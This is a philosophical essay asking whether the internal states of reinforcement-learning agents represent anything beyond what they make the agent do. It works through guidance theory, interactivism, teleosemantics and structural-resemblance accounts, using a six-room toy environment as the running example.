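# Whether the internal states of reinforcement-learning agents have content beyond their role in action

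## The question, and the parts of a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. The agent receives observations, takes actions, and after each action gets a number, the reward. It is trained to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers use the method to control robot arms, route vehicles and play games. Neuroscientists use the same algorithms to model how animals learn and choose, as Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*.

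A trained agent computes internal variables between observation and action, and people who build such agents commonly say that these variables represent the board, the maze or the road ahead. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a relaxed sense of the word from a demanding one. To an engineer, a representation is an internal encoding that a model can use for some operation. Philosophers of mind usually hold that tracking a feature of the world is not enough for a state to represent it, and that the state must also play the right kind of role in the system.

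The obvious role of a reinforcement-learning agent's internal states is to guide action. Training keeps an internal variable because it helps the agent earn reward. Does the variable have any content about the world beyond what it makes the agent do?

### The loop

At each time step, the environment is in a state s. The agent makes an observation and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives a reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats.

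An observation often reveals only part of the state, as when a robot's camera can't see behind a door. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats this as the normal case and holds that competent behaviour then requires an internal "belief" about the hidden state, which the agent updates as observations come in. "Belief" here is a technical term for a probability distribution over possible states, and using the word doesn't settle whether anything in the agent has content in the philosopher's sense.

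The word "state" is also ambiguous. It can mean the state of the environment, such as which room the agent is in, or the agent's latent state, a learned internal variable that the agent computes from its observations and uses for prediction or choice. A latent state usually discards much of the information about the environment. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the features that a deep network learns as a state abstraction, a mapping from many states of the environment to fewer internal ones, and the network's remaining layers as the part that estimates value from those features.

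### Policy, value and model

The policy is the rule, learned or given, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a state is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect from there:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

averaged over the ways things may go. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late rewards count for less. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the same quantity for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If an agent has correct Q-values for the best policy, it can act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one.

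Nobody hands the agent those numbers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how Q-learning, the method behind a well-known system that learned to play Atari games, gets at them from rewards alone. After each action the agent computes the temporal-difference error,

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a′ is the action that looks best in the new state, and shifts its old estimate Q(s, a) in the direction of the error. An action that leads to a good state thereby gains in estimated value even if it earned nothing at the time, and over many episodes the credit for a reward passes back along the sequence of actions that led to it.

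Butlin contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the trainer supplies the correct output for every input. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, but a Q-learner in a maze gets no labels for the places it visits, only reward and the next observation. Rusanen and colleagues conclude that a representation in reinforcement learning is judged by the reward it helps to earn, and that accuracy about the environment isn't the goal. This is a claim about the aim of training, so a state could still be accurate about the world as a means to reward. Whether it has to be is a separate question.

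Some agents also have a world model, a component or body of information that specifies which state follows from which action. A model-based agent plans by using this model to predict where each available action would lead, then picks the one with the best expected outcome. A model-free agent, such as the Atari player, has no world model and acts directly on its learned policy or Q-values.

The distinction between model-based and model-free agents describes how engineers build agents much more clearly than it describes what the agents contain. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the designers of model-based systems decide where the model sits and how the system learns it, which explains why it is there. But researchers have also reported map-like internal states in navigation agents that learned without any explicit model. There is also no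 consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* acknowledges at the outset. Even an explicit model need not copy its environment, since two models can differ in many details and still support the same value calculations (researchers call this value equivalence).

### Six rooms in a line

A toy environment makes the question easier to handle. Six rooms lie in a line:

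L – A – G – B – R – H

The reward is in G. In every other room of the line, the agent has two moves, "towards G" and "away from G". L and H are the ends of the line, so moving away from G in either room leaves the agent where it is. Each episode begins in a separate room, S, with one-way doors to L and R, and ends when the agent collects the reward. From G the agent can go to either side, which matters only if someone moves the reward. Each room has a sign with its letter, so no two rooms look alike.

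Suppose training leaves the agent with one internal state, X, that it enters in both L and R, and another, Y, that it enters in both A and B. Whichever door it takes out of S, it enters X, moves towards G, enters Y, moves towards G again, and collects the reward in the fewest possible moves.

The rooms the agent groups together still differ, though. In L, a move away from G leaves the agent where it is, while in R it leads to H. The agent never makes that move, so the difference doesn't affect its reward. How much grouping is acceptable depends on what the grouped states must have in common. One proposal, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Jong and Stone, is policy irrelevance, which groups states that have the same optimal action. By that standard, the agent could have merged L, A, B and R into a single state without losing any reward. Bisimulation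 is at the strict end. It merges states only if they match in reward and in what follows from every action, so it would keep L and R apart. The agent with X and Y falls between these two standards.

If X represents a room at all, it represents "L or R" rather than one of the two, because the agent enters X equally in both. X might instead represent a distance of two moves from the reward. This would explain why X and Y are separate states, since a reward two moves away has a lower value than a reward one move away. A third possibility is that X means only "move towards G". This fits everything the agent does, but the agent makes the same move in X and Y, so Y would mean the same thing and the difference between the two states would have no bearing on their content.

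### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) explains the distinction clearly. A vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, such as a pattern of firing in a rat's brain or a pattern of activity in one layer of an artificial network. Its content is what it represents. If X represents anything, it is a vehicle, and its content might be "two moves from the reward".

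A state that has content can be correct or incorrect. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, indicate where the rat is. Shea notes that if they fire as though the rat were somewhere else, it goes in the wrong direction and misses the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the distinction between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject, and a theory of content that does not allow for mistakes is flawed.

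If correlation alone determines what a state represents, the state can never be mistaken. Landau and Keren retell the standard argument for this, which is Jerry Fodor's. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in bad light sets it off. We want to say that the state represented a dog and was wrong. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in bad light", so if correlation fixes content, the state represented that and was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

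A version of this problem arises in the six rooms. Suppose the lamp in room A fails, and the agent misreads the sign and enters state X when it should have entered state Y. If X means "two moves from the reward", the agent has made a mistake. If X means "move towards G", it hasn't, since that is the right move in A. And if X means whatever it correlates with, one can always add "or in A with the lamp out" to its meaning, so that the state is no longer mistaken.

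The agent still reaches G on time, so the supposed misrepresentation has no failure to explain. For Shea and others, much of the appeal of representational explanation is that misrepresentation explains failure. Anyone who thinks X is about distance therefore needs another reason, perhaps from how the agent learns or from what else in the agent uses X.

### Three questions about one state

The puzzle about X combines questions that are better treated separately. The most basic is whether X represents anything at all. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show that the standard for representation differs between fields. In a loose usage fairly common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. Other researchers also require the information to be relevant to the agent's goals, or to be in a format that the rest of the system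 could read. Still others count a state only if it has effects downstream. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat whose brain carries detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls. The information is useless for solving the maze but becomes useful once the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. On the goal-based usage, then, whether the brain state represents the texture can change while the state itself stays the same.

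Butlin lays out a fairly demanding test from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, and the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. X seems to pass. Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier, passes too, though he uses this to show that Dretske's conditions are too weak a test of agency. But X correlates with being in L or R, with being two moves from the reward, and with its being a good idea to move towards G, and it is unclear which of these correlations explains why the agent learned the behaviour.

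That is the question of what fixes content. Shea reports that many philosophers separate it from the question of whether a state represents, though his own account answers both together. The candidates include what normally causes the state, what the state correlates with, and what its consumer does with it. The consumer is the part of the system that uses the representation, such as the part that selects actions. Another candidate is structural correspondence, a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among things in the world, like the match that lets a map stand for a city. In the six rooms the agent always passes from X to Y and then to G, which mirrors the order of distances, but whether the agent uses that order is a separate question.

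A further question is what sort of content X has. Shea distinguishes descriptive content, which is correct when it matches how things are, from directive content, which is satisfied when the condition it specifies comes about. "The reward is two moves away" is descriptive and "move towards G" is directive. One vehicle can have both sorts of content. A honeybee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. Shea also sketches a case in which a single place cell, a neuron tied to one location, means "I am here" when the senses drive it and "go here" when the rat sets it as a target.

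So someone who reads X as "move towards G" still attributes content to it, but only directive content. The dispute is over whether X also has descriptive content and, if so, what it describes.

### Three answers

The simplest answer is that a state's action role fixes all of its content. Action role is the part a state plays in turning perception into the choice and control of action, so states that play the same part have the same content. If choosing a move is the only part X and Y play, they have the same content, however different they look to a researcher who inspects the network. A defender of this answer can allow for subtler roles, such as the part a state plays in comparing two routes, and X and Y may then differ in content. But they would still have to differ somewhere in how they contribute to the control of action.

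A middle position is that a state's role in action partly determines its content. Perhaps a state has to guide action in order to represent anything, but what it represents also depends on the information it carries or on structural correspondence. Or perhaps the consumer's needs determine which of the state's many correlations fixes its content. On such a view, X could be about distance if the agent's distance from the reward helps explain why its use of X succeeds.

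The remaining answer is that a state's content does not depend on its present role in action. A defender may agree that X got its content from how the agent used it in training, but add that X keeps this content when the agent stops acting on it. Others would say that use was never needed and that having the right information or structure is enough.

One can build cases on which these answers differ. Suppose an engineer freezes the part of the network that computes X and Y and replaces the part that selects moves, so that the agent now walks away from G whenever it is in X. If a state's role in action fixes all of its content, the meaning of X has changed. If content is independent of present action role, X means what it did before, and the agent just responds to it differently. The middle position implies neither answer until its defender specifies which part of the content came from action.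 Changing the goal is a harder test, because the agent may stop grouping the same situations together. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests that the way cognitive agents represent states depends on their goals, and an agent that has to reach H can no longer treat L and R alike.

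## Theories that fix content by the guidance of action

If a state's role in action fixes its content, we need to know what counts as an action and what makes an action concern one thing in the world rather than another. The guidance theory of representation tries to answer both questions, and is unusually explicit in doing so. *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation* (Rosenberg and Anderson, 2004) sets out the theory in thirteen definitions. Rosenberg and Anderson object that causal theories concentrate on how the environment produces an internal state, and that no older theory gives enough weight to what the agent then does with that state.

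### The guidance theory

A vehicle, which Rosenberg and Anderson call a token, gives guidance when the systems that control the agent's behaviour can use its features to choose between actions or between ways of carrying out an action. The agent must also use tokens of that type "standardly", and not just once. This means that it has a lasting conscious preference, or a conditioned reflex, for using them to guide its dealings with some entity in a given kind of circumstance. An entity can be almost anything, including a property, a state of affairs or a number. The policy of a trained agent looks like a conditioned reflex in this sense.

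In the guidance theory, actions include some mental processes as well as movements. A motor process is an action if feedback from perception or cognition controls it and it can change the organism or the world. A mental process is an action if it is under intentional control and its results help to direct movement. Intentional control does not presuppose a mind; it requires only that attention, short-term memory, valuation, practice and the like can modify how the process runs. Working out which of two routes is shorter can therefore be an action, and a state that guides only this comparison has an action role even if it never triggers a movement. To use a state of an agent as a counterexample to the theory, a critic would have to show that it plays no part in planning or in revising values, as well as that it has no direct effect on the agent's motors.

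The next step is to connect an action to something in the world. The simplest connection is through the action's focus, which is whatever the agent ultimately monitors to find out how the action is going. An engineer who watches a gauge is monitoring the pressure in the engine, so the pressure is the focus and the gauge only indicates it. The focus doesn't need to have any causal effect on the agent. For example, someone who looks at a clock is monitoring the time of day, which has no causal effect on them.

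An action can also concern an entity because the agent assumes it has information about that entity. Rosenberg and Anderson explain this with the example of a computer that has to print a document. The computer reads character strings from its disk and uses them to decide where to send its commands and in what protocol. It treats the strings as information about the printer, but it doesn't contain another representation with the content "these strings are about the printer". The assumption consists in when the computer reads the strings, how it interprets their structure and what it does next. This is meant to stop a regress in which every representation would need another one to give it content. The strings would guide the computer just as well if a random number generator had written them and they happened to be right.

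Under a guidance-based definition, a token represents an entity for an agent, in given circumstances, if and only if the agent standardly uses the token to guide its actions with respect to that entity. A token may guide action well because it correlates with the entity or resembles it, but neither correlation nor resemblance gives the token its content.

The least finished part of Rosenberg and Anderson's theory is the idea of a motivating reason, the thing for the sake of which an agent acts. An action's focus depends partly on this reason. They want the idea to apply to things without representations, such as a plant that turns to the sun to get more light, because otherwise the theory would explain representation in terms of itself. They also tie it to rational interpretation, but take no position on the standards of interpretation. In the six rooms, "to get the reward" and "to reach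 G" are both reasonable accounts of why the agent moves, and the definitions give no way to choose between them.

### Gnats, moths and the state X

Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, describes a case much like that of X and Y. An imaginary frog has one pattern of brain activity when a gnat is in view and another when a moth is. A scientist could use the two patterns to tell gnats from moths, but the frog uses only the part of each pattern that gives the prey's location, and aims its tongue in the same way at both. Anderson argues that the frog at best represents "gnat or moth", and that both patterns have this meaning. If the frog used the difference between the patterns, say to choose between feeding strategies or to draw different inferences, they would differ in content.

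If X and Y do nothing except select the move towards G, they are like the frog's two patterns. The difference between X and Y may still matter during training, because Q-learning uses the estimate for Y to correct the estimate for X. The guidance theory counts revising values as a cognitive action only when the process is under intentional control. A fixed update rule that nothing else in the agent can modify probably doesn't qualify, though a planner that can choose which routes to evaluate is more likely to.

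A small addition to the environment gives X and Y different action roles. Let the reward be 1 and the discount factor 0.9, so walking to G is worth 1 from A or B and 0.9 from L or R. Suppose a button sometimes lights up in the agent's room, and pressing it yields 0.95 and ends the episode. The best policy is to press the button in L and R and ignore it in A and B. An agent that learns this policy uses the difference between X and Y, and a guidance theorist can say that the two states represent different distances from the reward.

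On the guidance theory, a representation is in error if the action it guides would fail, whether or not the agent takes that action. Anderson and Chemero (2009), in *Affordances and Intentionality*, return to the printer and suppose that part of the string makes the computer order it to staple the document, though the printer has no stapler. We would naturally say the string describes the printer wrongly. On the guidance theory, it is in error because the action it guides will fail. In the formal version, the token represents the entity as having some property, and the action fails because the entity doesn't have it.

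Suppose someone moves the reward from G to H. In room R, X sends the agent towards G. The move fails because the reward isn't in that direction, which suggests that X represented it as being there. In room L, X still sends the agent the right way, so X is in error only in R.

In the case of the broken lamp, whether X is in error depends on the button. Without the button, an agent that enters X in A still collects the reward. No action that X guides would fail, so there is no error. With the button lit, the agent presses it and gets 0.95 when it could have had 1, so X is in error for the choice to press.

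### Roberts's objections and the replies

Roberts (2009), in *Guidance, Selection, and Representation*, argued that the guidance theory can't explain an important kind of perceptual mistake. His example is the Titchener illusion, in which two discs of equal size look unequal because of the circles around them. In an experiment that used poker chips as the discs, people chose between them according to how big they looked, but opened their hands to fit the actual size. They misperceived the disc but still picked it up, so a representation can seemingly be wrong while the action succeeds.

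Anderson and Chemero reply that people in this experiment took two actions, each guided by a different representation. The representation that guided their choice of disc was in error, but the one that guided their grasp was correct. The reply is slightly awkward because the experimenters asked people to choose by whether they *thought* the discs were equal, and by that instruction they chose correctly. Anderson and Chemero acknowledge that their point would be clearer if people had been told to pick the larger disc. They add that a real counterexample would have to be a representation that is in error even though every action it supports would succeed.

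X in the dark room A looks like such a case, as long as there is no button. But it is a counterexample only if X means "two moves from the reward", and a guidance theorist will deny that it does, because nothing the agent does depends on the distance. Anyone pressing the objection would need a reason, independent of action, to assign X that content. The dispute over error therefore depends on the dispute over content and can't settle it.

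Roberts also objects that the theory leaves content indeterminate. A frog that snaps at a fly might represent it as a fly or as a black speck, and the same action can have different targets. Anderson and Chemero answer that the represented entity is whatever the action targets, however we describe it. Which description best fits the frog's state depends on all the actions the state supports across circumstances, and there may never be enough evidence to settle this. Two states that support the same kind of action can also represent different things, since one may guide running from a bear and the other running for a bus. This is a fair defence of the claim that the state picks out something definite, but it helps less with X, where the puzzle is largely about how X describes the agent's position.

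The remaining objection concerns an animal that heads for a certain shade of red because its only predator avoids regions of that colour. Rocks, trees and voles can all be red. If the animal steers by them, the guidance theory seems to imply that it represents rocks, trees and voles, which it cannot do. Anderson and Chemero answer that the animal's actions target the redness, not the object that has it, and that careful study of its behaviour would show this. Their answer seems right, and it suggests that we can study reinforcement-learning agents by varying one feature of the situation at a time and seeing which one their behaviour follows.

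Roberts proposes replacing guidance with the selection of actions, and says that representations depict affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers for an agent's goals. On this view, X would depict an opportunity to get closer to the reward. Anderson and Chemero reject this because they think that animals perceive affordances directly, and that representing them as well would add needless machinery. But they disagree about how much representation there is, and Chemero doubts that frogs represent flies at all.

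### Interactivism

Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, argues that the usual approaches to representation are incoherent because they treat all representations as encodings, like the dots and dashes of Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know about dots, letters and the rule that connects them. An encoding therefore gets its content from other representations and can't be the original source of content. Correlation with the world can't supply the content either, since a brain state that correlates with a table also correlates with the light from the table and with activity in the retina.

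Interactivism, Bickhard's alternative, begins with an agent that has to select its next interaction. A bacterium keeps swimming when it is heading up a sugar gradient and tumbles when it isn't. Swimming on helps the bacterium only if certain conditions hold, for instance that the substance it has detected is sugar. The selection presupposes those conditions, and they are its content. The bacterium doesn't need an internal description of sugar to make a selection with this content. In more complex agents, an internal state can indicate that an interaction is available and what its outcome would be. The state's content is whatever has to be true of the environment for the interaction to have that outcome.

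Such a content is false when the conditions don't hold, and the agent can detect this because the interaction doesn't go as indicated. Interactivists consider this very important, because an agent that can't detect its errors can't use them to guide its behaviour or to learn. A reinforcement-learning agent fits the theory well in this respect, since it learns by comparing expected results with actual ones.

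What X presupposes depends on how much the agent anticipates. If X and Y only select moves, each presupposes that its move eventually leads to the reward. A Q-learner also attaches an estimate to the move, which is 0.9 in X and 1 in Y (with the reward and discount factor as before, and no button). The estimate in X presupposes that the reward is two moves away, but nothing about whether the room is L or R.

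Now let the lamp fail in A. The agent enters X, moves towards G and gets a reward of 1. The episode ends there, so no future value is added, and the temporal-difference error is

1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1

The move succeeded, and on the guidance theory nothing was wrong. But the outcome differed from the one the estimate anticipated, and the agent has registered the mismatch, so an interactivist has grounds for calling X mistaken. The mismatch doesn't show what the mistake was, because a larger reward in G would produce the same 0.1. The Q-learner will respond by raising its estimate for X, which makes the estimate worse for L and R. If engineers stop the training and keep only the policy, this sort of error can no longer occur.

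### What the consumer needs

Unlike the theories so far, which appeal to what an agent does or anticipates now, Ruth Millikan's appeals to the past. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) bases it on the proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why things of a given type keep being reproduced. A mechanism may seldom perform its proper function. The eyeblink reflex, for example, is usually triggered unnecessarily, but it has survived because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye.

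A representation has a consumer with proper functions of its own, and a descriptive representation is true if the conditions the consumer needs to perform those functions in the normal way are met. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet guides someone who wants to stay dry. The belief can help as it is supposed to only if there is an umbrella in the closet, so that is its content. This also accounts for error, because a system can produce the state when the condition doesn't hold.

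Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, count reinforcement learning as a form of selection, so a theory based on evolution may also apply to a trained network. A rat presses a lever more often because food followed when it pressed the lever before. The earlier presses correspond to ancestors, and learning gives the rat's disposition to press a proper function. Pain and Mann describe the basic case as a sender and a receiver that cooperate. The receiver has to bring about some effect, but its success also depends on a state of the world that it can't observe, and it can respond only to the sender's signal. If it does better by responding to the signal than by ignoring it, the explanation of its success must include a relation between the signal and the state of the world. This relation is the signal's descriptive content.

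In the six rooms, the sender is the part of the network that computes X from the sign, and the receiver, or consumer, is the part that selects the move. Moving towards G has succeeded in the past because the reward was there, regardless of its distance, so for this consumer X and Y both mean that the reward lies towards G. If the consumer is instead the part that decides whether to press the button, its decision succeeds only if X occurs two moves from the reward, so the content of X includes the distance. The theory therefore has to specify which part of the agent is the consumer before it can assign a content.

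This is close to the guidance theory's verdict, but the two differ after training. Suppose an agent learned with the button, and engineers then remove the buttons and the part of the network that pressed them. When the lamp fails in A and the agent enters X, no action that X still guides would go wrong, so there is no error on the guidance theory, but on a theory like Millikan's X can still be false because its function comes from its history.

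The reverse case is a network that was never trained but has, by pure chance, the same weights as a trained one. On Millikan's view, its states have no proper functions and so no content. Anderson finds this hard to accept. If random events left an agent with an internal structure that it now uses successfully in all its dealings with water bugs, it would be odd to deny that the structure represents water bugs just because of how it arose. Similarly, how someone learned the piano explains why they can play, but it isn't part of the skill. In Millikan's favor, history provides a standard of correct working that doesn't depend on what the agent happens to do now, whereas the guidance theory has to get its standard from the agent's present aims.

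### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan calls states with both descriptive and directive content, like the honeybee's dance, pushmi-pullyu representations. When a hen gives its food call, the chicks come and eat. The call's directive content is that the chicks come, and its descriptive content is that there is food, because coming does them good only if there is. The call leads directly to the behaviour, and where the chicks go varies with where the food is. They don't have to infer what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

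She regards pushmi-pullyu representations as simpler than pure descriptions or pure directives, because an agent can use them without being capable of practical inference. An agent must combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure directive with facts, before it can use either, and that takes some practical inference.

X in the original environment fits this pattern well. It leads directly to a move, and the move succeeds because the reward lies in that direction, so X has both descriptive and directive content. On this account, the purely directive reading, "move towards G", is incomplete. But the descriptive content that Millikan's theory adds is only the condition on which the move's success depends, and that condition doesn't include distance.

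With the button, the agent's response to X depends on whether the button is lit, and X looks more like a description that the agent combines with something else. Pain and Mann allow that in complex systems descriptive and directive content can separate completely, so that a signal corresponds to a state of the world and doesn't prompt any single action. Artiga disputes this in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. He argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core principles of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. If he is right, anyone who accepts such a theory must hold that a learned state that describes the environment also carries an instruction.

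### What a consumer must be like

Critics charge that consumer-based theories admit too much, since almost any mechanism that responds to another could count as a consumer. In 2020, Butlin proposed fixing this by requiring an active consumer. When someone pulls the trigger of a flintlock pistol, a flint strikes a spark and the powder explodes. The spark has a producer and something that responds to it, but we gain nothing by calling it a signal to the powder about the trigger. Butlin treats vasopressin the same way. This hormone makes the kidneys return more water to the blood when the blood is too concentrated, and a causal description of the process leaves nothing out. An ant that smells an alarm signal and rushes to its source is different, because the ant can turn and run for many other reasons.

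It is hard to say exactly what the ant has that the kidney lacks. Being able to respond to one signal in several ways isn't enough to make a consumer active. A plant whose leaves close in response to a chemical might also produce a second chemical that sometimes blocks the first, and this wouldn't make its leaves any more active. Being able to produce the same behaviour in response to other inputs isn't enough either, since a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys wouldn't make vasopressin a message.

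Butlin's own condition concerns how the consumer is built. It involves two mechanisms, the smallest one whose function includes responding to the representation and the smallest one that generates the resulting behaviour, and neither may be a component of the other. In the ant, one mechanism detects the signal and a separate motor system does the running, so we can ask how the ant comes to run at the right time as well as how it runs. Representations help to answer the question about timing. In the kidney, the two mechanisms can't be separated. Butlin offers this as a sufficient condition for states that already have a producer and a consumer, and leaves open whether other states could qualify in another way.

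The agent isn't an active consumer just because Y leads to the same move as X. The second hormone also produced the same response in the kidneys, and that didn't make them active consumers. How X is wired to the move matters more. If X occurs in a robot with a separate motor controller that can also drive the robot towards G for other reasons, the condition is plausibly met. If X feeds directly into the one unit whose activity is the move, X resembles the spark.

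The condition is harder to apply inside a brain or a large network, because whether it is met depends on what we count as the behaviour. Activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex can represent how rewarding an outcome would be, and other regions combine this with information about which actions lead to which outcomes. If the behaviour is the calculation of a value for each action, the same subsystem may both respond to the outcome values and do the calculating, so Butlin doubts that the condition is met. But the condition is met if the behaviour is what the whole person does, because one system selects the action and another carries it out. The same choice about what to count as the behaviour arises for any agent that computes values before it acts.

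### Directive states and triggers

Butlin's condition for representation doesn't distinguish descriptions from instructions. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that philosophers have asked what makes a state a representation almost entirely with descriptive examples in mind, such as fly detectors and place cells. Yet neuroscientists also assign content to motor commands and error signals. Ward calls a state directive if it shapes what a system does, and asks when such a state is a representation and when it is only a trigger, a state that reliably causes one specific behaviour. For example, a motor neuron that makes a muscle contract is a trigger and doesn't represent the command "contract".

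Attributing directive content to a state helps to explain how a system reliably reaches an outcome when the behaviour needed to reach it varies. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, for example, may lead to grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions, depending on the object. The outcome stays the same, so it is useful to say that the state represents grasping. Ward therefore holds that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. This rules out the parts of the cerebellum that keep people upright while they throw a ball, since those parts contribute to almost everything people do.

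Ward argues that the guidance theory is mostly irrelevant here because it takes for granted that a state is a representation and explains only its content. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenberg and Anderson's claim that guiding action is what makes something a representation. The difference is better described as one of flexibility, since Ward's theory requires some flexibility in how a state leads to behaviour and theirs doesn't.

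Ward's account conflicts more sharply with a view common among philosophers who model representation as signalling. They call a signal directive when the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and descriptive when the response varies with the situation. X always leads to one move in the original six rooms, so they would count it as a clear directive. For Ward, the same fact suggests that X is a mere trigger with no content. She explains that signalling theorists assume they are dealing with representations and ask only which kind, so the two accounts answer different questions. Even so, her account may not support reading X as "move towards G" on the grounds that this is all X ever makes the agent do.

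Whether X leads to only one behaviour depends on how finely we describe what the agent does. If "towards G" is a single basic move, X is a trigger. If the agent has legs, and a controller has to turn "towards G" into a step to the right in L and a step to the left in R, then X leads to the same outcome in two ways and plausibly represents that outcome. Ward admits that her account has trouble saying when two behaviours are different, since a heart that beats at 80 and then at 90 beats a minute could also count as doing two different things. She suggests deciding this by the purposes of the explanation, or counting two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them as different. On the first suggestion, whether X represents anything depends on our interests, and the second still needs an account of what it is for a consumer to treat behaviours as different.

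Even if X passes the test, its content is an outcome for the agent to bring about. An agent that fails to bring about this outcome leaves the directive unsatisfied, but it was not necessarily wrong about its own location. Ward leaves open what misrepresentation would be for this kind of state.

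## Theories that require information, correspondence or error correction as well

In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski accepts that representations exist to guide action, but argues that a state can guide action without representing anything. If he is right, the guidance theory and interactivism both omit a requirement for representation, and X could select moves well without having any content.

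### What action guidance lets in

To illustrate the guidance theory, Gładziejewski describes a system that does nothing except approach some things and avoid others. One component, M, sends the command "approach" or "avoid" to the parts that move the system. Another component, D, switches M to "approach" when D is in state D1 and to "avoid" when D is in state D2. Suppose the system comes across food, D enters D1, and the system moves towards the food. If the system standardly uses D1 in this way, the guidance theory implies that D1 represents food, with a content like "food here, now".

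The agent in the six rooms has much the same design. X and Y correspond to D1 and D2, and the part that selects moves corresponds to M. The agent is simpler in one respect, because X and Y lead to the same command.

Gładziejewski judges such cases by the philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to show that it works as one inside the system, for instance by standing in for something. If we can explain the behaviour just as well by treating the state as a link in a causal chain, calling it a representation adds nothing. Ramsey used the test to argue against treating receptors, which are states that a particular feature reliably switches on, as representations. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and it is in the gun because it does, but it doesn't represent the trigger pull.

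Guidance theorists regard the frog's fly-catching mechanism as a simple case of representation, but Gładziejewski thinks it is just a receptor that guides action. Rosenberg and Anderson had defended the example by arguing that the links in the mechanism are not fixed. Bits of paper can activate the same brain cells as flies. And if a surgeon removes half of the region that contains these cells, the optic nerve eventually grows into the other half, and the frog snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that the paper and the fly are both small, dark and moving, which is enough to explain why they have the same effect. He adds that rewiring a light switch also changes what it does, but this doesn't show that the switch represents anything.

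Gładziejewski's example against interactivism is a simulated agent, built by Randall Beer, that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. A small neural network controls its movements. Beer found no state in the network that occurs only with circles or only with diamonds. Instead, patterns of activity that lead to catching and to avoiding compete until one prevails. These patterns seem to meet Bickhard's conditions for representation, because they make an action available and the action succeeds only in certain circumstances. Gładziejewski thinks this description is complete, and that calling the circumstances "content" only renames them. An interactivist could reply that content is something this simple. Gładziejewski answers that this stretches the word too far to be useful, so his argument depends partly on what we want to use the word for.

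Interactivists also rely on the agent's ability to detect its own errors. In response, Gładziejewski imagines two robots whose networks contain no representations. Engineers give both robots a signal that an action is failing. One robot uses the signal to correct its current movement, and the other uses it to change its connection weights so that it acts differently in future. Gładziejewski sees no reason why the delay should turn the second robot into a system with representations. A Q-learner works much like the second robot. When it leaves the dark room A and registers an error of 0.1, it has detected a mismatch, but on this argument the mismatch reveals a false representation only if we already have reason to think that X represents something.

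Gładziejewski's own proposal starts from three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, one follows a trail of little red balls, and one uses a map. Something guides each of them, but he argues that only the map is a representation, because its parts stand in spatial relations like those between parts of the city, and a worse match would make its user get lost more often. On his two-factor theory, a representation is a structure that guides action, and its success in doing so depends, non-accidentally, on its structural similarity to what it represents. Correlation can't be the second factor, because receptors have it too.

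The agent passes from X to Y to the reward, in the same order as the distances. But if an engineer made it enter X or Y at random in each of the four rooms, the order of its states would no longer match anything, and it would still reach G because both states lead to the same move. If there is a button, the agent would lose some reward when its states were random, but that would be because each state no longer correlated with a distance, not because a relation between the states no longer matched a relation between rooms. So X seems to fail the two-factor test with or without the button. An agent that worked out the length of a route by running through its states in order would be more likely to pass.

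### Whether structure can do the work

The two-factor theory needs structural similarity to separate representations from other guides to action. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that it can. A structural correspondence, in the definition he takes from Shea, is a mapping f from internal states to things in the world such that a relation V holds between two states exactly when a relation H holds between the things they map onto:

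V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Correspondences like this are easy to find. In one of Artiga's examples, a cell in a cricket's ear switches on when a bat emits ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on, and the ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than the background noise. The relation between the cell's two states then maps onto the relation between the two sounds. The cricket also escapes from bats because the cell is in the right state at the right time. If this counts as using a structural correspondence, a simple detector has a structural representation, and the distinction between maps and receptors disappears.

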